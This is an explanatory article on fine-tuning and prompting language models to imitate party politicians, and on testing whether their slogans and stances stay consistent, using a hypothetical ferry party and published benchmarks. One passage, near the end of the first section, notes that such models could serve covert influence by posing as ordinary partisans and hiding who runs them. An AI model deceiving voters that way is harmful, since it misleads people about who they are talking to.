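# Consistency of persona and message in language models fine-tuned to imitate political speech

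## What it means for a political imitation to be consistent

Developers and researchers can make a language model write like a party politician by training it further on speeches, posts or talking points (short, prepared claims or phrases that a political group wants its speakers to repeat). This gives the model a persona, which is the speaker its answers seem to come from, including that speaker's manner, values and positions. Such a persona can be consistent in some ways and not in others. A model may repeat a party's slogan in every reply yet take both sides of the same policy, or it may hold one side throughout without ever using the slogan.

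A hypothetical party on an island coast wants the ferries to stay in public ownership, and its slogan is "Our water, our boats". Its staff have ten years of speeches and leaflets and want a chatbot that answers voters as a party member would.

### Training and prompting

Given some text, a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during pretraining on a very large body of text.

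A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues documents and often fails to answer questions. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests and answer as an assistant. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave political questionnaires to five base models and 24 instruction-tuned conversational models. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% of the conversational models'. GPT-4's responses were unusable about a third of the time, mostly because it declined to express political preferences. Fine-tuning such a model to imitate a partisan has to overcome this tendency to decline.

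Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The ferry party's staff might pair voters' questions with passages from speeches. Each example then shifts the model's weights slightly, so that the party's words become more probable. The procedure does not distinguish slogans from policy, because it raises the probability of each next token in a speech whether that token is part of "our boats" or is the "no" in "no sale".

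Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) used r = 16 and α = 16 to fine-tune five models of 6 to 9 billion weights on speeches from the UK Parliament. They used QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory.

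In preference training, developers supply two answers to each question, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model to score answers as human raters would, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For the ferry party, a pair might be one answer against a sale and one in favour. Such a pair isolates the stance, meaning the side an answer takes on a stated proposition, if the answers differ in little else. If only the preferred answer contains the slogan, the model may learn to repeat the slogan without learning the policy.

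In role-play prompting, a user or developer instructs the model to speak as a given person or partisan, without changing its weights. The model relies on what it learned about such people in training. If a small party hardly appears in the pretraining text, the model has to rely on what parties of that type usually want. Few-shot prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, and puts a few example answers in the prompt for the model to follow.

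Findings about fine-tuned political models do not carry over to role-playing ones, or vice versa. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) compared the two in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*. The fine-tuned models matched the target ideology better and produced less angry and toxic language about opponents, but they did worse on reasoning tasks and hallucinated more.

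### Message discipline

Message discipline means keeping to the agreed talking points whatever the question. Campaigners teach it as a skill. Beautiful Trouble's *Stay on message*, a guide for activists, recommends that interview talking points, banner slogans and visuals all support one core message. A disciplined ferry-party spokesman asked about school meals will return to the subject of ferries within two sentences.

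*In Control but Incoherent*, an undated political science working paper on the US Congress, defines message discipline as the similarity between an ordinary member's speech and one by a leader of the same party on the same topic and day. The measure uses an embedding model, which turns each speech into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A score near 1 means the two speeches are almost the same.

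One of the paper's examples comes from the health care debate on 3 November 2009. The Republican leader, John Boehner, attacked the Democrats' plan as a "government takeover of health care" that would raise insurance costs. Representative Luetkemeyer used nearly the same phrase and also stressed what families could afford, and the two speeches scored 0.83. Representative Coffman, another Republican, worried about jobs and small businesses, and his speech scored 0.49.

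Coffman was off message, but his stance had not changed, because he was still criticising the same plan from the same side. A speaker can also stay on message while shifting stance, for example by repeating the leader's phrase but leaving room for a deal.

Real parties are not perfectly disciplined either. In floor speeches from 1973 to 2016, senators were less on message when their party held the majority, by roughly one to two and a half points on a hundred-point scale. The paper's explanation is that a governing party has to argue over details and sell its policy to different constituencies. In the House, where the majority controls the agenda and largely chooses who speaks, a majority without the presidency was slightly more disciplined. The differences are small, but they mean that a model can be faithful to its training text and still depart from the leadership's message.

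### Slogans, stances and time

The simplest kind of consistency to check is repetition of the slogans. A tester counts how often "Our water, our boats" turns up.

Paraphrase consistency means giving the same stance when a question is reworded or reformatted. The ferry model should answer no to "Should the council sell the ferries?" and yes to "Should the ferries stay public?". Using both wordings helps detect a model that tends to answer yes to any question, since it would pass the second wording and fail the first.

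Slogans and stances can each be stable or unstable, which gives four combinations:

| | Stance holds across wordings | Stance changes with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Slogan in every answer** | "Our water, our boats. No sale, and no private lease either." | "Our water, our boats" ends an answer against a sale, and also an answer in favour of a "partnership" that hands the fleet to a private operator |
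| **Slogan comes and goes** | The model argues from fares in one answer and winter sailings in another, and opposes private operators in both | The model sounds like a friendly local councillor and sides with whatever the question suggests |

A model that repeats a party's slogans but does not keep to its positions is the hardest to detect, because each answer sounds like the party when read alone. A score for similarity to party speeches could also miss the inconsistency. A model that keeps the positions but not the slogans would not satisfy a campaign manager, but it is a better guide to what the party wants.

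A consistent imitation also persists through a conversation. Suppose a voter spends thirty exchanges complaining about the ferries' losses. By the end, the model may still oppose a sale, or it may have slid back into sounding like an even-handed assistant. This gradual departure from the assigned or trained persona is called persona drift, and it can affect slogan and stance separately. Single questions cannot detect it. Rozado, for instance, cleared the chat history before every questionnaire item, which kept the answers from influencing one another but left persistence untested.

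### Converse's constraint

Cross-issue coherence means taking stances on different issues that fit together as the imitated group's stances do. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who described a belief system in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) as a set of ideas and attitudes that some form of "constraint" binds together. In the static case, constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. In Converse's example, someone who opposes the expansion of Social Security is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalisation, federal aid to education and a sharply progressive income tax.

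Converse measured how strongly answers on different issues went together among candidates for the US Congress in 1958 and among a cross-section of the electorate. Between pairs of domestic issues, the average coefficient was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. Between domestic and foreign issues, it was 0.25 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public, and between issues and party preference, it was 0.39 and 0.11. The public's answers on two domestic issues were therefore slightly less closely related, on average, than the candidates' answers on a domestic issue and a foreign one.

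Converse argued that logic explains little of this. The Shakers practised plain dress, celibacy and withdrawal from the world, yet they prized labour-saving inventions and built a prototype of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to distrust machinery. In Converse's account, a very small number of people assemble such combinations, and everyone else receives them as packages and can learn which ideas go together without learning why. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup, 2022) later examined whether constraint arises from principled reasoning, as scholars often assume, or from social pressure.

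Party speeches are packages of this sort. A model could learn from them that opposition to a ferry sale goes with opposition to leasing out the harbour, without learning why. The standard for coherence is therefore the party's record. If the party that opposes the ferry sale favours private buses inland, a model that extends public ownership to the buses applies the principle more consistently than the party does, but imitates the party less accurately. A model of ordinary voters should have even less tightly connected opinions, because the public's opinions in Converse's survey were less closely linked than the candidates' were.

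His coefficients describe how opinions vary together across many people, so they cannot be applied directly to one set of answers from one model. Researchers can instead compare that set with the party's stances issue by issue, or generate many speakers and correlate their answers. An overall left-right score is a poor substitute because, as Rozado points out, a score near the centre can come from moderate views throughout or from left and right views that cancel out.

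Converse also described a dynamic form of constraint, the probability that a change in one idea will require changes elsewhere in the system, which is harder to test for. In his example, a voter who likes both a party and one of its policies learns that the party has switched sides on that policy. The voter can turn against the party or give up the policy, and whichever gives way was less central. A tester could put the ferry model in the same position by stating that the party now supports a sale. If the model changes its stance, it is following the party's name, whereas if it breaks with the leadership, it is following the policy. It might also accept the sale but still end with the slogan "Our water, our boats". Whether any of these patterns counts as belief depends on which account of belief one accepts.

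### From speech generators to campaign chatbots

Valentin Kassarnig's *Political Speech Generation* (January 2016) describes a program that let the user set the stance by choosing a party and a vote, for or against, before it generated any text. The program had counted word sequences in 2,771 speeches from US congressional debates of 2005. To choose each word, it looked up which words had followed the previous five in speeches with the chosen party and vote, and weighed those candidates against a second model that favoured vocabulary typical of the topics so far.

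Ten test speeches averaged 2.3 out of 3 for grammar and 1.5 for content. Even the content marks seem generous, because a speech with full marks moves from contaminated drinking water to nursing homes, the "death tax", fluid retention and community grants. The printed labels are probably swapped, since the speeches labelled as Democratic opposition urge colleagues to pass bills, while several labelled as Republican support attack Republicans.

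DeepDrumpf, a Twitter bot that imitated Donald Trump, followed in March. Bradley Hayes, a researcher at MIT CSAIL, built it by training a neural network on a few hours of transcripts (MIT CSAIL, 2016). The network wrote one letter at a time. After an "M" it was fairly likely to produce an "A", then a "K", and so on to the end of "Make America Great Again". A slogan could thus emerge from letter frequencies, with no position behind it. Hayes also chose the best 140 characters from each output of 1,000 (Popular Science, *An AI Donald Trump Bot Is Making Twitter Great Again*), so some of the persona's consistency came from his selection.

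Large pretrained models made it easy to generate fluent sentences, and partisan chat models followed, among them Rozado's LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. Koniaris and colleagues built similar models using a dataset of 447,778 parliamentary speeches, each labelled by party, topic and chamber, so that one model can imitate any of eleven affiliations. Conservative and Labour speeches make up more than four-fifths of the dataset, so the smaller parties' personas are based on far less text. Their benchmark, ParliaBench, includes a consistency measure, but it tracks how evenly a model's quality scores hold up across parties and topics, so a model could do well on it and still reverse its stance when the question changes.

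Simulation is one reason to build such systems. Koniaris and colleagues cite earlier projects in which language-model agents negotiate coalitions or play US senators. Korver and colleagues think campaigns, partisan media and advocacy groups could also use such systems, including to draft campaign material.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms use chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Convos.ai, a vendor whose clients load their websites, speeches and press releases into its agent. Its founder says the agent will discuss nothing else. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, reports more than 3 million messages and 35,000 conversations with voters. Supplying an agent with approved material is closer to prompting than to fine-tuning, and neither firm's results show what fine-tuning does.

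A parody chatbot from August 2026 stayed almost entirely on message. Scott Wiener's congressional campaign in San Francisco launched ConnieChan.ai, which posed as his rival Connie Chan and mocked her voting record. When asked about homelessness, which was not among its suggested topics, it replied only that it was "not equipped to share my record on that one", according to SFist's *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot* (2026). The bot could hardly contradict itself on subjects where it took no stance. Instructions to a stock model could produce the same behaviour, so this example too is no evidence about fine-tuning. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to replace Pelosi enters the AI group chat* (2026) reported that Wiener soon withdrew the bot after a public rebuke from Nancy Pelosi.

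The same techniques would suit covert influence, in which a model poses as an ordinary partisan and hides who runs it. Persistence would matter most there, because people may return to talk to the model for weeks. Open campaigning is sometimes hard to distinguish from covert influence because most US states, according to CBS News, do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

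## How researchers test whether a model's positions hold

One answer against selling the ferries is weak evidence that the ferry party's chatbot opposes a sale. The answer may depend on the question's wording, the order of the options or chance. Researchers therefore ask about the same issue many times, vary the wording and order separately, and count how often the stance stays the same. They developed most of the tests below on stock instruction-tuned models, and the results describe those models unless otherwise noted. The procedure also works on models fine-tuned to imitate partisan speech.

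### The steps of a test

The tester starts with propositions on which the party has a known position. Voting advice applications, which match voters with parties before an election, are a good source because the parties have answered the questions themselves. This means nobody has to decide which answers count as left-wing, as the writer of a general ideology quiz must. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) uses 239 statements from such applications in seven European countries. The ferry party's staff could draw ten propositions from its manifesto and voting record. These should cover fares, harbours and buses as well as ownership, since ten questions about the sale would all measure the same position.

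Each proposition then needs several wordings. Four for the sale might be:

- the original, "The council should sell the ferries"
- a paraphrase, "The council should find a private buyer for the ferries"
- a negation, "The council should not sell the ferries"
- a semantic opposite, "The council should keep the ferries"

The paraphrase shows whether the stance depends on particular words. It has to be neutral, because loaded wording can shift a model's stance by itself. Ceron and colleagues had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of every statement, and native speakers checked a sample of 60. The two reversed versions show whether a model agrees, or disagrees, with any statement it is given. The team used both kinds of reversal, which helps identify why a model fails. A model that handles "keep" correctly but fails on "should not sell" probably has trouble with negation, and its position on the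 ferries may be stable.

Researchers swap the order of the answer options to check whether a model favors whichever comes first. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that the base version of Mistral Nemo answered "Support" to every item when that option came first and "Oppose" to every item when the order was reversed. Its positions would have looked perfectly stable if they had tested only one order.

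A tester can make the model pick from listed options, called forced choice, or let it answer in free text, where it can argue, hedge or decline. Forced choice is easier to score, but voters will write to the ferry chatbot in their own words, so a stance that appears only under forced choice is of little use to the party. The tester also opens a new conversation for every question, as Rozado did, and tests persona drift separately.

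Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Ceron and colleagues generated 30 responses per prompt, which let them check whether the majority was larger than chance would produce. Thirty coin tosses split 21–9 or wider only about 4% of the time. Other researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. This makes results repeatable but hides near-ties, because a model that gives "no" a probability of 51% answers "no" every time, just like one that gives it 99%.

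The tester next classifies every answer as for, against or neutral, and counts refusals instead of discarding them. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six stock assistants and also counted answers that took no position as refusals. On abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with other users. Averaging only the answers that took a position would have hidden this pattern. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to imitate a partisan could return to an assistant's neutrality on half of the questions and still look perfectly consistent if the tester scored only the other half.

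Ceron and colleagues counted a statement as evidence of a model's politics only if the model kept its stance through every variation. Larger models did so on more statements than smaller ones. On those statements, the larger models favoured environmental protection and the welfare state but also law and order, and they had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. This strict rule keeps testers from mistaking random variation for a political position. The number of discarded statements is also an essential part of the result, because a chatbot imitating a party does not represent its programme if it is firm on only three propositions out of ten.

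Finally, researchers should put the same questions to people, who also contradict themselves. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever their content, a habit known as acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the effect. If ferry party members reverse themselves on one proposition in ten when the wording changes, the party can't reasonably expect its chatbot to be more consistent. The chatbot should be compared with party members rather than the general public, whose opinions Converse found to be less tightly connected.

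### A worked example with the ferry party

Suppose the staff put ten propositions to a model in the four wordings above, which gives 40 answers. They first convert each answer into a stance on the party's policy, so that "no" to a sale and "yes" to keeping the ferries count as the same. Four answers form six pairs, and the score for a proposition is the share of pairs that agree. If all four answers fall on one side (4–0), 6 of 6 pairs agree. A 3–1 split leaves 3 of 6, and a 2–2 split leaves 2 of 6. In general, when k of n answers fall on one side and the rest on the other, the agreement is

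[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

The staff average this over the ten propositions and set it beside two simple counts, the answers that match the party's position and the answers that contain "Our water, our boats". Three invented models might score as follows:

| Model | Splits over ten propositions | Average agreement | Answers matching the party | Answers with the slogan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
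| Slogan-heavy | two 4–0, three 3–1, five 2–2 | 0.52 | 27 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Plain-spoken | eight 4–0, two 3–1 | 0.90 | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Always agrees | ten 2–2 | 0.33 | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The slogan-heavy model sounds like the party in 39 of 40 answers, but its agreement score is barely above the 0.50 that coin tosses would average. The plain-spoken model uses the slogan in fewer than a third of its answers and almost never changes sides. The column for matching the party is necessary because agreement does not measure which side a model takes. A model that opposed the party on every issue, including the sale, in all 40 answers would still score 1.00 for agreement.

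Without reversed wordings, the model that always agrees would appear perfectly consistent. Had the staff used four versions of "The council should sell the ferries" without reversing any, it would have agreed four times and scored 6 of 6, as it would on every proposition. With one reversed wording, each split becomes 3–1 and the average falls to 0.50. With two, each split becomes 2–2 and the average falls to 0.33, the lowest possible score for four answers that all take a side. This is worse than coin tosses would do, because the model contradicts itself systematically. A test with equal numbers of original and reversed wordings therefore distinguishes this habit most clearly from a real position.

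Neutral answers lower the score further. If two answers oppose the sale, one supports it and one is neutral, only one of the six pairs agrees. The test also has only ten propositions, so the average falls by 0.07 if one of them goes from 4–0 to 2–2. A small gap between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Models can also tend to answer "no". Braun asked five stock models questions about legal texts, first with two named options and then as yes/no questions about one of them. In English, the yes/no format increased the number of answers that rejected the named option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also gave many "no" answers when the question was "Do you disagree…?", so Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

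His own counts look more like a tendency to reject the statement than a tendency to answer "no". Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times when the format was neutral, but gave the equivalent answer, "No, I do not disagree", only 1,390 times. Either tendency would produce 2–2 splits in the ferry test, so the reversed wordings detect both. However, tests on legal texts cannot measure how strong the effect is on political questions.

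### The Political Compass Test and its critics

Much of the research on models' politics has relied on the Political Compass Test, which lacks these safeguards. The test is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents rate each one on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10, but does not publish the formula.

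Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed twelve papers in which language models took the Political Compass Test. In ten of them, the prompts pushed the model to pick one of the four options, and only three included any check on robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. The researchers then tested ten models themselves, all now several generations old. When no instruction forced a choice, four of the ten never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant did so on about three-quarters of the propositions. If a model takes a side only when the tester insists, that side is poor evidence of a settled position, although some earlier researchers had described forced answers as a way to reveal a model's underlying views.

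The team tested paraphrases on the two models that complied best with forced choice, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They changed only the request before each proposition, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". Across ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. The overall scores also moved, and each model's two most distant results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for 2020.

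The answers changed again when the prompt asked for free text, in the form of a blog post or podcast contribution with a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority position on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, always from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in free text. A change in politics alone would probably not produce reversals in only one direction, so part of the effect may come from a habit of agreeing with listed statements. Free-text answers were only slightly more stable, since small changes to the prompt still produced contradictory answers on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where people will use them, adding extensive robustness checks and limiting claims to that setting.

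The test still has defenders. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices miss much of what a model might say, but argues that they make large comparisons manageable. It also cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. That finding is compatible with the criticism, since both models in the paraphrase experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart while many of their individual answers reversed. A stable average over 62 propositions may be enough to describe the general lean of a stock assistant, but a party cannot use it to predict whether its chatbot will oppose the sale when a voter phrases the question differently.

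Later work separated the causes of the instability, including fine-tuning. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used four open instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion weights and the ten request wordings from the earlier study. They varied the temperature, the number of candidate tokens and the number of beams (alternative drafts that the program develops in parallel). Only the number of beams made a significant difference, and only in one model. They call the scores "possibly robust" to generation settings, which is suitably cautious because they tried two values of each. The wording of the request had strong effects.

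Fine-tuning also changed many of the models' answers. Kamal and colleagues trained each model separately on eight datasets, four with political content and four politically neutral controls, such as film reviews. Training significantly shifted the social scores of all four models and the economic scores of three. Between 27% and 60% of individual answers changed, depending on the model, including changes only in strength, such as from "strongly agree" to "agree". Neutral text changed the answers about as much as political text did. In Llama, 48% of answers changed after training on a neutral question-and-answer dataset, and 46% changed after training on a Canadian political one.

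If the ferry party's model gives different answers after training on ten years of speeches, the staff could easily misread the shift, because the cause may be the speeches or simply the act of training. To find out which, they would have to train a second copy on a similar amount of neutral text and compare the two copies' answers. They would need to use several wordings, because in two of the four models the effect of fine-tuning depended on how the request was phrased.

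The content of the training data may still influence the direction of a shift, even where it does not influence the number of changes. Among the Llama answers that changed, 74% moved left after training on political conversations, compared with 28% after training on neutral ones. The political datasets also included news articles and summaries, which differ greatly from one party's speeches.

### Comparing models with voters

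Kamal and colleagues treat such instability as a sign that the test is invalid for models, arguing that people do not change their answers when someone rewords the instruction. This argument overstates human consistency. Röttger and colleagues point out that question wording also affects people, though much less than it affects language models.

Aldahoul and colleagues measured a different kind of inconsistency: how much each voter or model mixed conservative and liberal answers. They took 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a US survey of 60,000 voters, and put them to stock models with no partisan fine-tuning, using role-play prompts that told the models to pretend to be a US voter. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The variance is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of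 conservative answers, so it is 0 when every answer falls on one side and 1 when the answers split evenly.

The median voter scored 0.79 and strong partisans averaged 0.61. The models averaged 0.60, so on this measure they were about as consistent as strong partisans. In an exploratory comparison, Aldahoul and colleagues also tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
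|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The base models were about as inconsistent as the median voter, or more so, while the instruction-tuned versions were close to strong partisans in consistency. Three model families are a small sample, but all three changed in the same direction. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model's positions more coherent. If so, further training meant to produce a helpful assistant can also make a model's positions more uniform.

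However, because the variance depends only on p, a model that becomes more one-sided automatically scores as more consistent. Llama's share of conservative answers fell from 26% to 17% after instruction tuning, which necessarily lowered its variance, so the shift to the left and the gain in consistency are largely the same finding. A high variance is also ambiguous, since it can come from random answers or from firm positions that do not all fall on one side. A faithful imitation of a party with mixed positions would therefore score as less consistent than a model that gave the left-wing answer every time.

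The variance also does not measure consistency across paraphrases, because it uses only the most common answer to each question. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this separately by rephrasing the instruction and comparing the answers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.7. For a model that supports and opposes equally often, this means giving the same answer on about 85% of questions. They describe the positions as "essentially invariant" to the wording. That is fair for estimating a model's overall lean, but generous for a model meant to state a party's policy, since rewording would reverse its position on about one question in seven.

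A model's consistency also depends on the type of question. On congressional bills and Supreme Court cases, the same models switched between the two parties' usual votes, with a median variance of 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for cases. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute this to the texts, which seldom make it obvious which side is liberal or conservative. Survey questions about abortion or gun control carry familiar political cues, so tests that use them may overestimate how broadly a model's positions hold. The ferry party's test would be more informative if its ten propositions included a harbour by-law without such cues.

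### Using a language model as the judge

Staff can label 40 free-text answers by hand, but for thousands, researchers usually have another language model, known as a judge, label the stance. This works well when the answers are clear. Röttger and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 200 responses and found that GPT-4 was 99% accurate on one model's answers and 100% accurate on the other's. However, the prompts had demanded a clear stance, and a judge that always chose "disagree" would have been right about the 79% of responses that disagreed with the proposition.

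Judges are less reliable on more difficult material. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares its three judges with three people on 100 responses from the experimental condition in which the judges had agreed least. The two groups' average ratings on a left-right scale had a correlation of only 0.63. When Aldahoul and colleagues had three judges classify replies to real users' political questions as liberal, conservative or neutral, the average kappa between judges was just 0.38.

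Some of this disagreement arises because the answers can be ambiguous, even to people. When human annotators disagree, no judge can match all their labels. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three human annotators rated 200 open-text responses, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.77, compared with 0.79 between the three model judges.

Random errors by a judge make a model look less consistent than it is. Suppose the ferry model opposes the sale in every answer, but the judge mislabels one answer in ten at random. Two labels will agree only if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A perfectly consistent model would score 0.82, and the staff might look for a fault in their training data.

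Systematic errors in judging can make a model look more consistent than it is. A judge may learn to associate "Our water, our boats" with opposition to the sale and label every answer containing the slogan as opposed. It would then rate the slogan-heavy model as almost perfectly consistent, though this is the kind of model the test was meant to expose. Adding more judges does not help if they share the bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen from different parts of the political spectrum and calibrated them with a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer. The judges differed little from one another, but they gave the balanced answer an average of 15.5 on a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning.

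*Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures whether models treat countries differently in international conflicts, shows how to check for such problems. Its main judge came from a different developer than the models being tested, and a second judge from another model family also scored every response. The researchers repeated the scoring with the countries' names masked, which made little difference, and two people rated 50 pairs of responses without seeing the judge's assessments. The equivalent for the ferry party would be to remove the slogan and the party's name before the judge labels an answer, then see whether the labels change.

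Mistakes can also enter before the judge starts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) builds its test from politicians' social media posts, which a classifier first sorts into controversial and uncontroversial. When its researchers examined wrongly labelled stances, they found that some of the original posts were not controversial. "The ferries should be safe" would cause the same problem in the ferry test, because no party opposes it, so no answer to it reveals a side. The staff should therefore check both the propositions and a sample of the labels by hand. The sample should include answers that pair the slogan with a stance the party rejects.

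## How training on political text teaches slogans and style

Most tokens in a political speech have little to do with the speaker's political side, so fine-tuning can make a model sound much more like a party while teaching it little about what the party wants. Whether the model also learns the party's stances depends largely on how closely wording correlates with stance in the training text.

### Why the training loss favours style

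During fine-tuning, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability the model assigned to the actual token wₜ given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3 nats to the sum, one with a probability of 0.37 adds about 1, and one with a probability of 1 adds nothing.

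In an invented example, a 20-token answer from the ferry party has 19 style tokens and one token that decides the stance, such as the "no" in "no sale". Fine-tuning lowers the loss on each style token from 3.0 to 1.0 nats, a total reduction of 38 nats. It also raises the probability of the stance token from 0.5 to 0.95. Although this makes the stance nearly certain, it reduces the loss by only about 0.64 nats, less than 2% of the total improvement.

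Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between three equally likely tokens. In the illustration, the outcomes compare as follows:

| | Loss per style token | Probability of the party's stance | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 0.50 | 2.88 | 17.9 |
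| Style and stance learned | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Only style learned | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| Style learned, stance reversed | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 3.0 |

A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a stance. The model in the last row takes the wrong side 19 times out of 20, even though training cut its perplexity to a sixth. The ferry party's staff could not use the training curve to tell these models apart, and would have to test the models' answers.

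Training still corrects the stance, even though style tokens outnumber the stance token, because the loss acts on every token. It pushes up the model's raw score for the correct choice with a force of 1 − p, where p is that choice's current probability. At the start, this force is 0.5 for the stance token and 0.95 for each style token.

Style and stance are also correlated in real text. A speaker who calls a bill a "government takeover of health care" almost certainly opposes it, so a model that learns the phrase is learning language that fits only one side. Training a model on style can shift its political answers even when the training text takes no stance.

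*Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) found that a model trained on the speeches could predict a speaker's party from the wording, and that members typically changed how they spoke after switching parties. However, coalition partners also grew to sound more alike, while opposition parties diverged from the government. Part of what looks like a party's style may therefore come from being in or out of power. If the ferry party spent all ten years in opposition, its chatbot may still sound like the opposition after the party wins.

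Training also differs from use in that the model predicts each token from the real speech up to that point. Once the speaker has said "we will not sell", the arguments against a sale are fairly easy to predict. A model can therefore become good at continuing a stance without becoming equally good at choosing one, which it often has to do when answering a voter's question.

### Fluency and party alignment in ParliaBench

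In ParliaBench, the benchmark of UK parliamentary speech, Koniaris and colleagues measured language quality and party alignment separately. They gave the same prompts to their five models before and after fine-tuning. Most prompts named a debate for the model to address and gave the party, topic and chamber. The final comparison covered 27,560 generated speeches, about 2,800 from each version of each model.

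To measure fluency, they calculated each speech's perplexity under GPT-2, an older model that stayed fixed throughout. For party alignment, they took the cosine similarity between the generated speech's embedding and the average embedding of the party's real speeches. A judge model also rated each speech for political appropriateness. Each cell below shows the average before and after fine-tuning.

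| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Party alignment (0–1) | Political appropriateness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 → 31.6 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 6.2 → 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.8 → 102.4 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 6.5 → 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.4 → 29.4 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 5.6 → 6.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 44.9 → 36.0 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 7.3 → 7.1 |
| Yi 6B | 81.4 → 42.8 | 0.42 → 0.58 | 5.4 → 7.3 |

Fine-tuning significantly improved results for 45 of the 70 combinations of model and measure, but fluency and party alignment did not always improve together. Mistral became more fluent but slightly less like the parties it was imitating, while Gemma became more like them but its perplexity got worse.

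Party alignment still doesn't measure stance. A speech for selling the ferries and a speech against it would share most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings could be close to the same average. A second measure, Political Spectrum Alignment, finds the political orientation whose speeches are most similar to the generated one and multiplies that similarity by 1 − d/12, where d is the distance from the intended orientation on a scale from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). A speech three points from its target loses only a quarter of its score.

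The results by party also suggest that the alignment score depends on how uniform a group's language is. The fine-tuned models scored highest, at 0.60, when imitating the bishops in the House of Lords, who contributed 1,150 speeches to the dataset, and scored 0.55 when imitating the Conservatives, who contributed 263,513. Koniaris and colleagues attribute good alignment to plentiful data and a coherent ideology, but plentiful data cannot explain the bishops' higher score. Bishops may speak more like one another than Conservatives do, which would make their average easier to match.

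The judge's score for political appropriateness comes closest to measuring stance, and it rose in four of the five models. But this single score covered both whether the stance matched the party's usual position and whether the language followed Westminster conventions. It could therefore have risen because the models imitated parliamentary courtesies more convincingly, without any change in the positions they took. No human raters checked the scores.

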